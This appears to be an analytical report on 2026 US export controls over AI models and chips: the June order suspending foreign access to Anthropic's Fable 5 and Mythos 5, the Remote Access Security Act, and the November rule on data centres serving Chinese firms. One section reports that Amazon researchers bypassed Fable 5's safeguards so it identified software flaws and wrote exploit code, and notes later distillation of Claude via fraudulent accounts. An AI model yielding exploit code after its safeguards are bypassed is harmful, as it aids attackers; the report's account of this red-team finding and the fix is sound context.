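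The rule works best on customers who sign large contracts and must produce company records, and much less well on people who lie when they open an account. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately. Anthropic said it had built systems to detect coordinated use, shared technical signs of it with other companies, and tightened checks on the types of account most often abused.

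The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had accessed its models through other companies' relays, which hid where the requests came from. OpenAI said it removes users who appear to be copying its models in this way.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then got round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

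The US government learned of their report. According to Axios' *Scoop*, an official said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another official as calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. From then on it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) mentions a deadline of 90 minutes. Anthropic complained that night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter contained no details of the security concern.

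Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but never on this scale.

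The order depended on immigration status as well as nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the export rules' definition of a foreign person excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States. A Chinese citizen with a green card could therefore keep access, while a Canadian engineer on a temporary work visa could not.

Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Its older models remained available. Americans lost access too, as did Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that the complete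 shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but it is hard to see how Anthropic could have sorted its users by nationality in one evening.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order.

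On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* adds that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable. OpenAI was also holding back its new model, GPT-5.6. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had asked the company to limit the model to vetted partners, so its customers faced a similar restriction without an export order.

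Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing and faster warnings about serious bypasses. Commerce had used a rule based on nationality to change what the model would do, and none of Anthropic's changes helped it tell foreigners from Americans.

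At a congressional hearing in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the letter and said it had not needed review by other departments. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for new models. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies.

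### Is answering a prompt an export?

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and only text reaches Canada. The order treated this as an export that needed a licence. That was hard to reconcile with BIS's opinions of 2009 to 2014, which were still on its website and did not treat remote use as an export.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule on military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they say that using those grounds against every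 foreigner in the world is unprecedented.

The case against the order is strongest for foreigners inside the United States, because export law applies to them only when technology or source code is "released" to them. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology and that potential access is not enough. Harvard Law Review points out that a Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

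Commerce could reply that a user who asks enough questions can train another model on the answers, as Anthropic itself had accused Chinese developers of doing. By analogy with how export law treats software, that possibility does not turn every answer into a release of the model. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the machine-readable version of a program, but the rules still don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

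A better argument for Commerce is that some of the model's answers could themselves be controlled. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that controlled "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote working instructions for one of these items, the text might be controlled technology, and the user would have received it. This would justify controlling some answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones, which the company and the government disputed. Lutnick's letter also named the models, not any particular kind of answer.

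Critics of the order also cite Congress. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. This suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS did not already have that power. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that the House text appears to cover finished software, and therefore access to AI models, while the Senate's version covers only rented machines. If Congress passed the Senate's version, the dispute about prompts would remain.

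Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, challenged the order in federal court on 23 June. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the shutdown threatened its existence. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

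If sending a reply to a foreigner is an export, BIS could regulate many online services besides Anthropic's, starting with security software that looks for flaws. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which BIS meant only to stop these two models from producing dangerous output.

### What a provider has to know

The three kinds of restriction would affect the same people quite differently. The table compares a provider that does not serve China, one that applies Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule, and one that is subject to the June order.

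| Who is using the model | Location rule | Ownership rule | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at the Shanghai company, connecting through a relay in Singapore | Barred, but easily missed | Barred | Barred |
| Singaporean employee of its Singapore subsidiary | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Chinese citizen at a British bank in London | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Chinese citizen with a green card at a Californian company | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
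| American employee of an American company, visiting Shanghai | Barred | Allowed | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the letter also covered sending the model out of the United States, whoever received it.

The Shanghai company could not have avoided the June order by using a relay, setting up another subsidiary or moving its engineers to Singapore, because its engineers would still have been foreigners. It could have used an account in an American's name, but that would have been a violation of the order rather than arbitrage.

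A nationality rule is very hard to avoid without lying, but it also demands much more of the provider. Looking up a network address is automatic and costs almost nothing. Checking who owns a company requires company records, but only for business customers. To apply the June order, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship or residence from every user, including Americans, because it could not otherwise tell who was American. Even at $1 each, checks on 200 million users would cost $200 million. Many people would also refuse to send a passport to a chatbot company, and the copies would have to be kept secure.

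Some of Anthropic's customers build products on its models for users of their own. Anthropic knows that Legion is a customer, but it would also have to learn the nationality of Legion's developers, and possibly of every lawyer who uses Legion's software. After the order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on their users' nationality.

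The partial release of 26 June avoided most of this work. Once an organisation was on Lutnick's list, its foreign employees could use Mythos 5 too, so Anthropic had to identify only the organisation and not each employee's nationality. This was practical for Mythos 5, which had a small number of vetted users, but would not have been for Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

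## November 2026: US licences for data centres serving companies from China and other embargoed countries

Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the data centre will provide a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The rule covers the Shanghai company's 1,000 rented H100s, which could previously run in Malaysia without a licence. BIS issued the rule while Congress was considering a bill to regulate remote access more directly.

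### The Remote Access Security Act

US export law gives the government power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would add remote access to that list. In the House debate, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, argued for the bill by saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, 2026). The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, after a committee had approved it by 51 to 0.

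The House text defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a location other than the item's. The use counts only if the Commerce Secretary determines that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Negligent access is enough, although the bill does not lower the standard for criminal liability.

RASA would not restrict anyone by itself. BIS would still have to decide which items, countries and uses to control, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). BIS would have to tell two congressional committees about planned regulations, but would not need their approval.

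The Senate's version, S. 3519, is a good deal narrower. The think tank IAPS compares the two and recommends something in between:

| | House text | Senate text | IAPS's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, entities and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including Hong Kong and Macau | No change to the Senate text proposed |
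| Services | Any network connection, apparently including finished software | IaaS | IaaS and PaaS |

Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor of the bill, told the House that it covered users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That is true of the Senate text, but the House text contains no list of countries, so a Commerce Secretary could use it against a Canadian. Lutnick's June order on Anthropic's models applied to Canadians without relying on the bill.

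IAPS argues for adding PaaS because the Senate text would cover a Chinese company that rents bare machines to train a model, but not one that trains the same model on a managed platform. A provider could then avoid the law by adding a layer of its own software to the same chips. IAPS's suggested wording would include managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model.

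That wording would close the gap, but it nearly covers finished software too. Some AI developers let customers fine-tune a model through a web page without choosing a machine. IAPS warns that a very broad law would give the executive sweeping authority over ordinary software, but also sees a chance for Congress to settle whether BIS can control access to AI models.

The Senate text may have another gap. According to IAPS, it refers to entities "located or headquartered in" the listed countries and to persons subject to their jurisdiction. It is doubtful that this covers a subsidiary with its own head office in Singapore, such as the one ByteDance used to rent chips in Norway.

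An earlier version of RASA stalled in the Senate in 2024. In July 2026 Freshfields said the current version had a meaningful chance of passing, either alone or as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. The Washington Sun reported in early December that Congress was considering stricter chip controls in that bill. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), still listed RASA among upcoming legislation.

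### A BIS rule that BIS did not write

BIS filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on publication three days later. In its announcement, BIS attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which had also directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

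*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia. But the government was already interested in remote access. Since July, BIS's enforcement staff had been listing countries where Chinese companies rented chips.

The rule's unusual authorship probably has little effect on its legal force, because BIS issued it as an amendment to its own regulations. It may matter more in practice, because BIS's licensing officers must now interpret definitions that other departments wrote.

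According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, BIS used the export control law of 2018 to impose the 132-page rule without prior notice or the usual consultation, and the public can comment only afterwards, until 19 January 2027.

One argument for issuing the rule without advance notice is that notice encourages companies to rush to act before the rule takes effect. Reuters reported on 12 November that a major Chinese cloud provider and smaller AI labs interested in South-East Asia were rushing to rent chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Signing a lease early would have gained these companies little, because the rule also applies to existing services, but early chip shipments would have been harder for BIS to undo. The drawback of issuing the rule so quickly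 is that operators have to comply with definitions that nobody outside the government had commented on.

### What needs a licence

The rule controls hardware according to its use. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls this an "end-use control", and nowhere in it does BIS declare that every remote session is an export. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an item in-country if three things are true:

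- The item is an advanced AI chip, a computer containing one, or certain related software or technology.
- The company has "knowledge" that the item will go into a data centre that provides computing power to or for a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China.
- That computing power exceeds 12 million TPP.

The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States, so a building in Norway counts just as much as one in Malaysia.

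A supplier cannot avoid "knowledge" by deliberately not asking questions, because being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. If an operator orders 5,000 H100s and its Chinese-language brochure offers large clusters to AI companies in Shenzhen, a supplier who reads the brochure and asks no questions probably has knowledge. The supplier probably lacks knowledge if it asks and is given convincing false documents.

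BIS expects exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers and to find out whether anyone in the embargoed countries or Macau owns or controls part of them, directly or through other companies. This check is broader than the licence test. If a Shanghai fund owns 30 percent of a company headquartered in Singapore, the data centre operator should find that out, but the stake alone does not make the company Chinese under the headquarters test.

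The licence requirement's effect on a Malaysian operator is close to a know-your-customer duty, which applies because the operator's data centre contains American chips. The customer identification rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would not have applied to the same operator.

The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, which includes access through resellers. If the Malaysian operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Singapore reseller, which then rents them to the Shanghai company, the operator is providing indirect access. The phrase "to or for" probably also covers outsourcing, such as when the operator trains a model on the Shanghai company's instructions and delivers only the finished file.

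US export rules often exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, typically up to 25 percent. Morrison Foerster explains that companies cannot use this exemption here if anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use. The change may not matter much for AI servers, since chips usually make up most of their price.

Commercial recommender systems are exempt. These are the programs that choose which product an online shop displays or which video a social media app plays next, and BIS considers them less of a security threat than advanced AI models. ByteDance is probably among the main beneficiaries, because TikTok depends on such a system.

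The exception is large because recommendation systems and language models can run on the same chips. Suppose ByteDance rents 2,000 H100s and uses 1,400 for recommendations and 600 for a language model. Only the 600 would count towards the threshold, so the operator would need no licence. If ByteDance moved another 200 to the language model, the count would pass the threshold, and an IaaS provider might not notice.

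BIS will review licence applications case by case, a milder policy than the presumption of refusal it applied in January to Chinese subsidiaries buying chips abroad. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying America's best chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Whether that is true will depend on how BIS decides the applications.

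### 758 H100s

One H100 has a TPP of about 15,831, so 758 of them have a total of 11,999,898. That is 102 short of 12 million, and one more chip exceeds it. (Multiplying the chip's rated 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second by eight gives a TPP of 15,832, in which case the 758th chip already exceeds the threshold.)

| Chips that Chinese companies use | Total TPP | Above 12 million? |
|---|---|---|
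| 700 H100s at one site | 11.1 million | No |
| 1,000 H100s at one site | 15.8 million | Yes |
| 500 H100s at each of two unlinked sites | 7.9 million each | No |
| 500 H100s at each of two linked sites | 15.8 million together | Yes |

The number is much lower for newer chips. The threshold is reached with a little over 300 B200s or about 200 GB300s, which would fill fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The smallest rental that reporters have traced, at about 2,300 Blackwell chips, is around seven times the threshold.

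A cluster just under the threshold is still useful. At 40 percent of full speed, 758 H100s would perform 10^25 operations in about 380 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with that much computation has systemic risk, though the largest models now use far more.

Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two halls on the same campus that share a job queue would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether two sites would qualify if the Shanghai company rented 500 chips from each of two operators and used its own software to spread a training run over both. The sites might then work as a unified whole without either operator knowing about the other, and the knowledge requirement would probably protect both operators.

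The threshold also depends on how operators count customers. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in some places and for "companies" in others. If two unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 500 H100s in the same building, a careful operator would count all 1,000 together. Morrison Foerster treat the threshold and how computing power is added up as key issues for public comment, and suggest that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese companies from the rest.

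This allows a workaround similar to the structuring that Egan and Heim described in banking. A company could rent 750 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites, 7,500 in total, without any operator passing the threshold. It could not easily train one large model that way, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange data. But it could run ten smaller experiments or answer users' questions, since each site could work alone.

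### Chips that are already abroad

BIS applies the licence requirement to later changes of use as well as to new shipments, because a rule covering only new shipments would have missed the chips already in Malaysia. If an operator imported 2,000 H100s for European customers and wants to start renting 1,000 of them to the Shanghai company in 2027, it needs a licence first. Morrison Foerster note that the requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original export.

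Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions".

BIS requires a licence for a change of use, and ignoring that requirement is a violation. An operator whose tenant has been there since 2025 has not changed anything, which may be why BIS threatens the operator's future supplies instead of calling the continued service illegal. The threat is serious for an operator that plans to buy the next generation of chips, but weaker for one that has 1,000 ageing H100s, a tenant with a long lease and no plans to expand.

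Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect can be completed without a new licence until 21 December if they meet certain conditions, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises the SemiAnalysis article.

### Five countries and an American exemption

BIS also required a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the tenants are. It considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

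Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from this second requirement if the supplier files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. They are not exempt from the rule about Chinese tenants. So the two requirements can apply separately or together:

| New delivery after 19 November 2026 | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the tenant? |
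|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian operator, for a local bank | Yes | No |
| 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian operator, for the Shanghai company's subsidiary | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 H100s to an American cloud's Malaysian site, for the same subsidiary | No, but reports | Yes |
| 1,000 H100s to a British cloud's Norwegian site, for the same subsidiary | No | Yes |
| 700 H100s to that Norwegian site, for the same subsidiary | No | No |
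| 1,000 H100s to an American cloud's site in Virginia, for the same subsidiary | No | No |

The same rule repeals most of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the government had never enforced. The repeal removes the worldwide licence requirement, the control on the weights of powerful closed models and several licence exceptions. The bureau keeps the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, along with an exception for companies that make advanced chips and servers.

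The new rule may be stricter for a small Malaysian buyer than the Diffusion Rule it replaces. The Diffusion Rule would have let a company in Malaysia import up to 1,699 H100s a year without a licence, and that allowance was presumably among the exceptions BIS removed.

### Why BIS controlled the hardware

BIS told a cloud provider in 2009 that computing capacity is a service not covered by its export regulations, and its later opinions followed the same reasoning. To treat every remote session as an export, BIS would have had to reverse those opinions and argue that existing law already gave it this power, although RASA's supporters in both parties had told the House that the law did not clearly do so.

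BIS avoided most of that argument by controlling the chips. It has long restricted shipments according to what the buyer will do with the goods, and renting computing power to a Chinese company is now one of the uses it restricts. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule materially narrows BIS's old position without entirely overturning it. Logging in from Shanghai to use an application on a server in Singapore still does not, by itself, count as receiving an export.

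The licence requirement falls on the supplier and the operator, not on the tenant, so enforcement depends on companies that may be in Malaysia or Norway. A tenant that lies about its parent company can still break general export law. The requirement also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad, as CSET noted in 2023. The Virginia rental in the table remains legal for the same reason.

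The rule on later changes of use is probably the part most open to legal challenge. BIS can argue that training a Chinese company's model is a different end use from processing a Malaysian bank's payments, so the switch is an in-country transfer. An operator could answer that its own use of the chip has not changed, because it was renting out computing power before the switch and still is. BIS has previously taken the view that a visiting repairer does not receive a transfer if the owner keeps control of the machine, which would help the operator.

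RASA would remove much of this uncertainty, because BIS could then require a licence for remote access whether the data centre is in Virginia or Malaysia. Until Congress passes it, an operator that challenges BIS could cite the bill as evidence that BIS does not yet have that power.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

BIS also makes claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster call these claims significant but contestable, and warn clients that the claims may affect enforcement risk.

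Most of the evidence supports the operators. Wiley writes that before November, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in countries where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. Freshfields said much the same in July. Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsored RASA, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Since the lawmakers trying to prohibit remote access in 2026 thought it was still legal, it would be strange to expect operators to have known in 2025 that it was illegal.

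The answer may differ for particular deals. Freshfields mentions two older risks: remote access to controlled technology can be an export, and Americans need a licence to support certain activities. If an operator ordered its chips only after a Chinese tenant had agreed to take all of them, BIS could also argue that the chips were "for" that tenant and needed a licence under the 2023 headquarters test. That argument is much weaker if the data centre already had its chips and was looking for customers.

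A bank that has lent money against 10,000 chips in Johor will also want to know whether the original sale was lawful, and BIS can withdraw its May 2026 assurance to "bona fide operators" at any time.

### What host countries have to bear

The licence requirement for the five countries applies to a Malaysian hospital as well as to a Chinese tenant. The Diffusion Rule's country caps had the same weakness. The requirement also puts local operators at a disadvantage, because an American cloud company can bring chips into Johor without a country licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. Some local operators might respond by selling to an American company, which would be lawful and would give Washington more control over the site.

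BIS also said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". The consequences could include import restrictions, further chip licence requirements, a lower status in the US export system, and blacklisting of the companies involved. This makes it harder for Singapore to maintain the position its ministers took in 2025, that it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. Under Malaysia's permit system, the government does not learn who is using the chips that stay in the country.

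The justification for singling out these countries is smuggling, and SemiAnalysis has published some evidence of it. Nanos and colleagues report that China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan records shipping to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. The servers that arrived through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server costs.

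The trade figures are good evidence that many expensive AI servers reached China through South-East Asia, but weaker evidence of how many, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At roughly 7,000 H100s per 10 megawatts, that would power about a million H100s. This is above Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 but within its range. The trade figures support action on Malaysia and Indonesia more clearly than on Brazil.

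A country licence and a tenant rule also deal with different problems. If an operator openly rents 1,000 chips in Johor to a Chinese company, the chips stay in Johor and the rental does not appear in trade figures. The tenant rule would have been enough to stop that rental. The country licence helps when the operator is lying about its tenants or plans to sell the machines, because BIS can examine the buyer before the chips are shipped.

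### Moving the headquarters, or using other chips

A Chinese company can no longer avoid the licence requirement by adding a subsidiary or choosing another third country, but it could still do so by moving its real headquarters. ByteDance would have to move much of its management and would probably face a confrontation with the Chinese government. A start-up with 40 employees could move much more easily, by making a Singapore company the ultimate parent and relocating the founders there.

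A company whose founders, board and most engineers move has relocated, which is arguably what the rule is meant to encourage. If only the board meetings move, the operator has to judge whether the company's headquarters is in Singapore or Shanghai. The due-diligence requirement should alert the operator to Chinese owners, but gives no guidance on how to decide where the headquarters is.

The other way to avoid the licence requirement is to use chips that do not depend on American technology, such as Huawei's. Chinese companies were already short of these, so switching will not help researchers who need more computing power this winter. Companies that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia are potential customers for Chinese ones, however, and the effect could be larger over several years, as CSIS warned when it discussed the Diffusion Rule.

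BIS tried to limit that substitution in the same rule. Factories and packaging companies already had to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted data-centre chip, unless they could show otherwise. The new rule leaves them fewer ways to show it if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have a foreign factory make an AI chip it has designed. The change does not affect chips made in China.

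### The first weeks

Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Nvidia's sellers were refusing to supply "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, if any of their capacity would go to Chinese companies. Under the rule, a neocloud in Norway could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence. In early November, Nvidia itself was still willing to accept partners with up to 49 percent Chinese use.

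The sellers have reason to be cautious. They have more orders than chips, so they lose little by turning away one customer, while a mistake about a tenant could bring an investigation. Because of this caution, the 12 million threshold may matter less in practice than one would expect from the arithmetic.

Nanos and colleagues also cite a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. According to other reports they cite, Dell and Supermicro have told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order, some operators with Chinese tenants are looking for buyers for their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused lending to such projects.

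SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At the price Tencent pays Oracle, that would lease about 180,000 chips for five years. The delayed contracts may still go ahead if BIS grants licences. The count also covers only about two weeks, when many companies had probably paused their deals while their lawyers read the rule.

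Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, normally releases a major model every six months, but expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is the worst case, since BIS may approve some licences and small clusters need none. But if suppliers continue to refuse anyone with Chinese tenants, Moonshot could lose more capacity than the rule would take away.

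According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may now train their models in China and run them abroad. That would reverse the "train abroad, serve at home" pattern that people in the industry described to Caijing. The threshold is one reason to expect this, because a company can spread the work of answering users over many small, unlinked sites much more easily than it can spread a training run. Developers would then have to do their most demanding work on the chips they can buy, make or smuggle into China.

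## How customers, workloads and chip locations can be checked

Under the November 2026 rule, an operator has to find out where a tenant's ultimate parent has its headquarters and, because recommender systems are exempt, roughly what the tenant is running. It cannot read either fact directly off its machines. A supplier worried about smuggling needs to know whether its chips are still in the building where it delivered them. There are ways of checking each of these facts, but reliably establishing one does little to establish the others.

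### India's customer records and the VPN companies that left

India already has a broader version of the customer identification rule that BIS proposed in 2024 and never finished. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, issued it on 28 April 2022 as *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act*. It covers data centres, cloud providers, companies that rent out virtual servers, and VPN providers. These providers must record each customer's name, address, contact numbers, network addresses, dates of hire, purpose and "ownership pattern", and keep the records for at least five years after the customer leaves. BIS's proposal covered only foreign customers and would have required keeping records for two years.

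Only the ownership entry might help an operator trace a Singapore subsidiary to its parent in Shanghai, but CERT-In did not define that entry or mention ultimate parents. All the information has to be accurate, but providers have to validate only names, addresses and contact numbers. CERT-In (2022) postponed that validation until September 2022. CERT-In's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022* gave the penalty for breaking the rule as up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 rupees (then about $1,300), or both.

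Several VPN companies, whose customers pay partly for the promise that no such records are kept, moved their servers out of India. ExpressVPN (2022) announced in June that it was removing its Indian servers but would still give customers Indian network addresses. Servers in Singapore and Britain would supply those addresses, according to The Record's *ExpressVPN pulls servers out of India over cybersecurity law* (2022). Surfshark also announced that it would leave. Inc42's *After ExpressVPN And Surfshark, NordVPN To Remove Servers From India* reports that NordVPN planned to shut its Indian servers on 26 June, the day before the rule took effect. Private Internet Access also began supplying Indian addresses from Singapore, according to TechRadar's *How VPNs in India are going virtual*.

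This was regulatory arbitrage in the narrow sense, since only the servers moved and the customers and service stayed the same. CERT-In responded that the rule covered any VPN provider serving Indian customers, wherever the provider was, which based the rule's reach on the customers rather than the servers. CPO Magazine wrote that it was unclear how hard the government would pursue the companies that had left. VPNs were still legal in India in July 2026. *Will VPNs Be Banned In India?* (Vatsa, 2026) lists the 2022 directions among the rules that VPN providers face, along with a new order to block gambling sites.

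A cloud provider with thousands of AI chips could not leave so easily. A VPN relay is an ordinary server that a company can replace in days, while a cluster of 1,000 H100s needs a building with enough power and cooling. The cloud provider's customers also pay for computing power more than for secrecy. The Indian case is therefore better evidence about services that are easy to move than about AI data centres, and it doesn't show whether the cloud providers that stayed in India keep accurate records.

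### Asking 3,773 agents for an anonymous company

Banking and company law offer better evidence on whether businesses ask for identification when rules require it. *Global Shell Games* describes how, around 2011, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tried to buy companies whose owner nobody could trace. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation agents in 182 countries. These agents set up companies for clients, typically for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. International standards require that authorities be able to find a company's real owner, which in practice usually depends on the agent having asked for proof of identity.

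Every email requested a company and stressed confidentiality, and nearly all versions asked which documents the agent would need. The other details varied. Some consultants came from low-risk countries such as Norway. Others worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption, or were citizens of a country associated with terrorism who worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Some emails mentioned penalties for breaking the rules, and some offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the versions to agents at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording.

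In 48 percent of the replies, the agent did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government-issued photo document, and in 22 percent the agent asked for none at all. Both percentages count refusals as replies. About 30 percent of the agents willing to sell a company asked for no documents, based on counts in a later paper. Although many agents never answered, a customer outside the United States would have needed only about 12 emails, on average, to get an offer of an anonymous company.

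The agents also paid little attention to risk. About 8.9 percent of emails from the apparently corrupt consultants led to an offer that required no documents, compared with 8.7 percent of the low-risk emails. The share was lower for the apparent terrorist financiers, at 5.4 percent. Offering extra money reduced the share of emails that led to a request for certified documents from 18.9 to 14.2 percent, which Findley and colleagues call a precipitous fall, but it also reduced the share that led to an offer requiring no documents, from 8.7 to 6.0 percent.

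Agents in tax havens did better at checking identities than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Several countries that regulate these agents had nearly perfect records. This suggests that identity checks can work if somebody supervises the people who carry them out.

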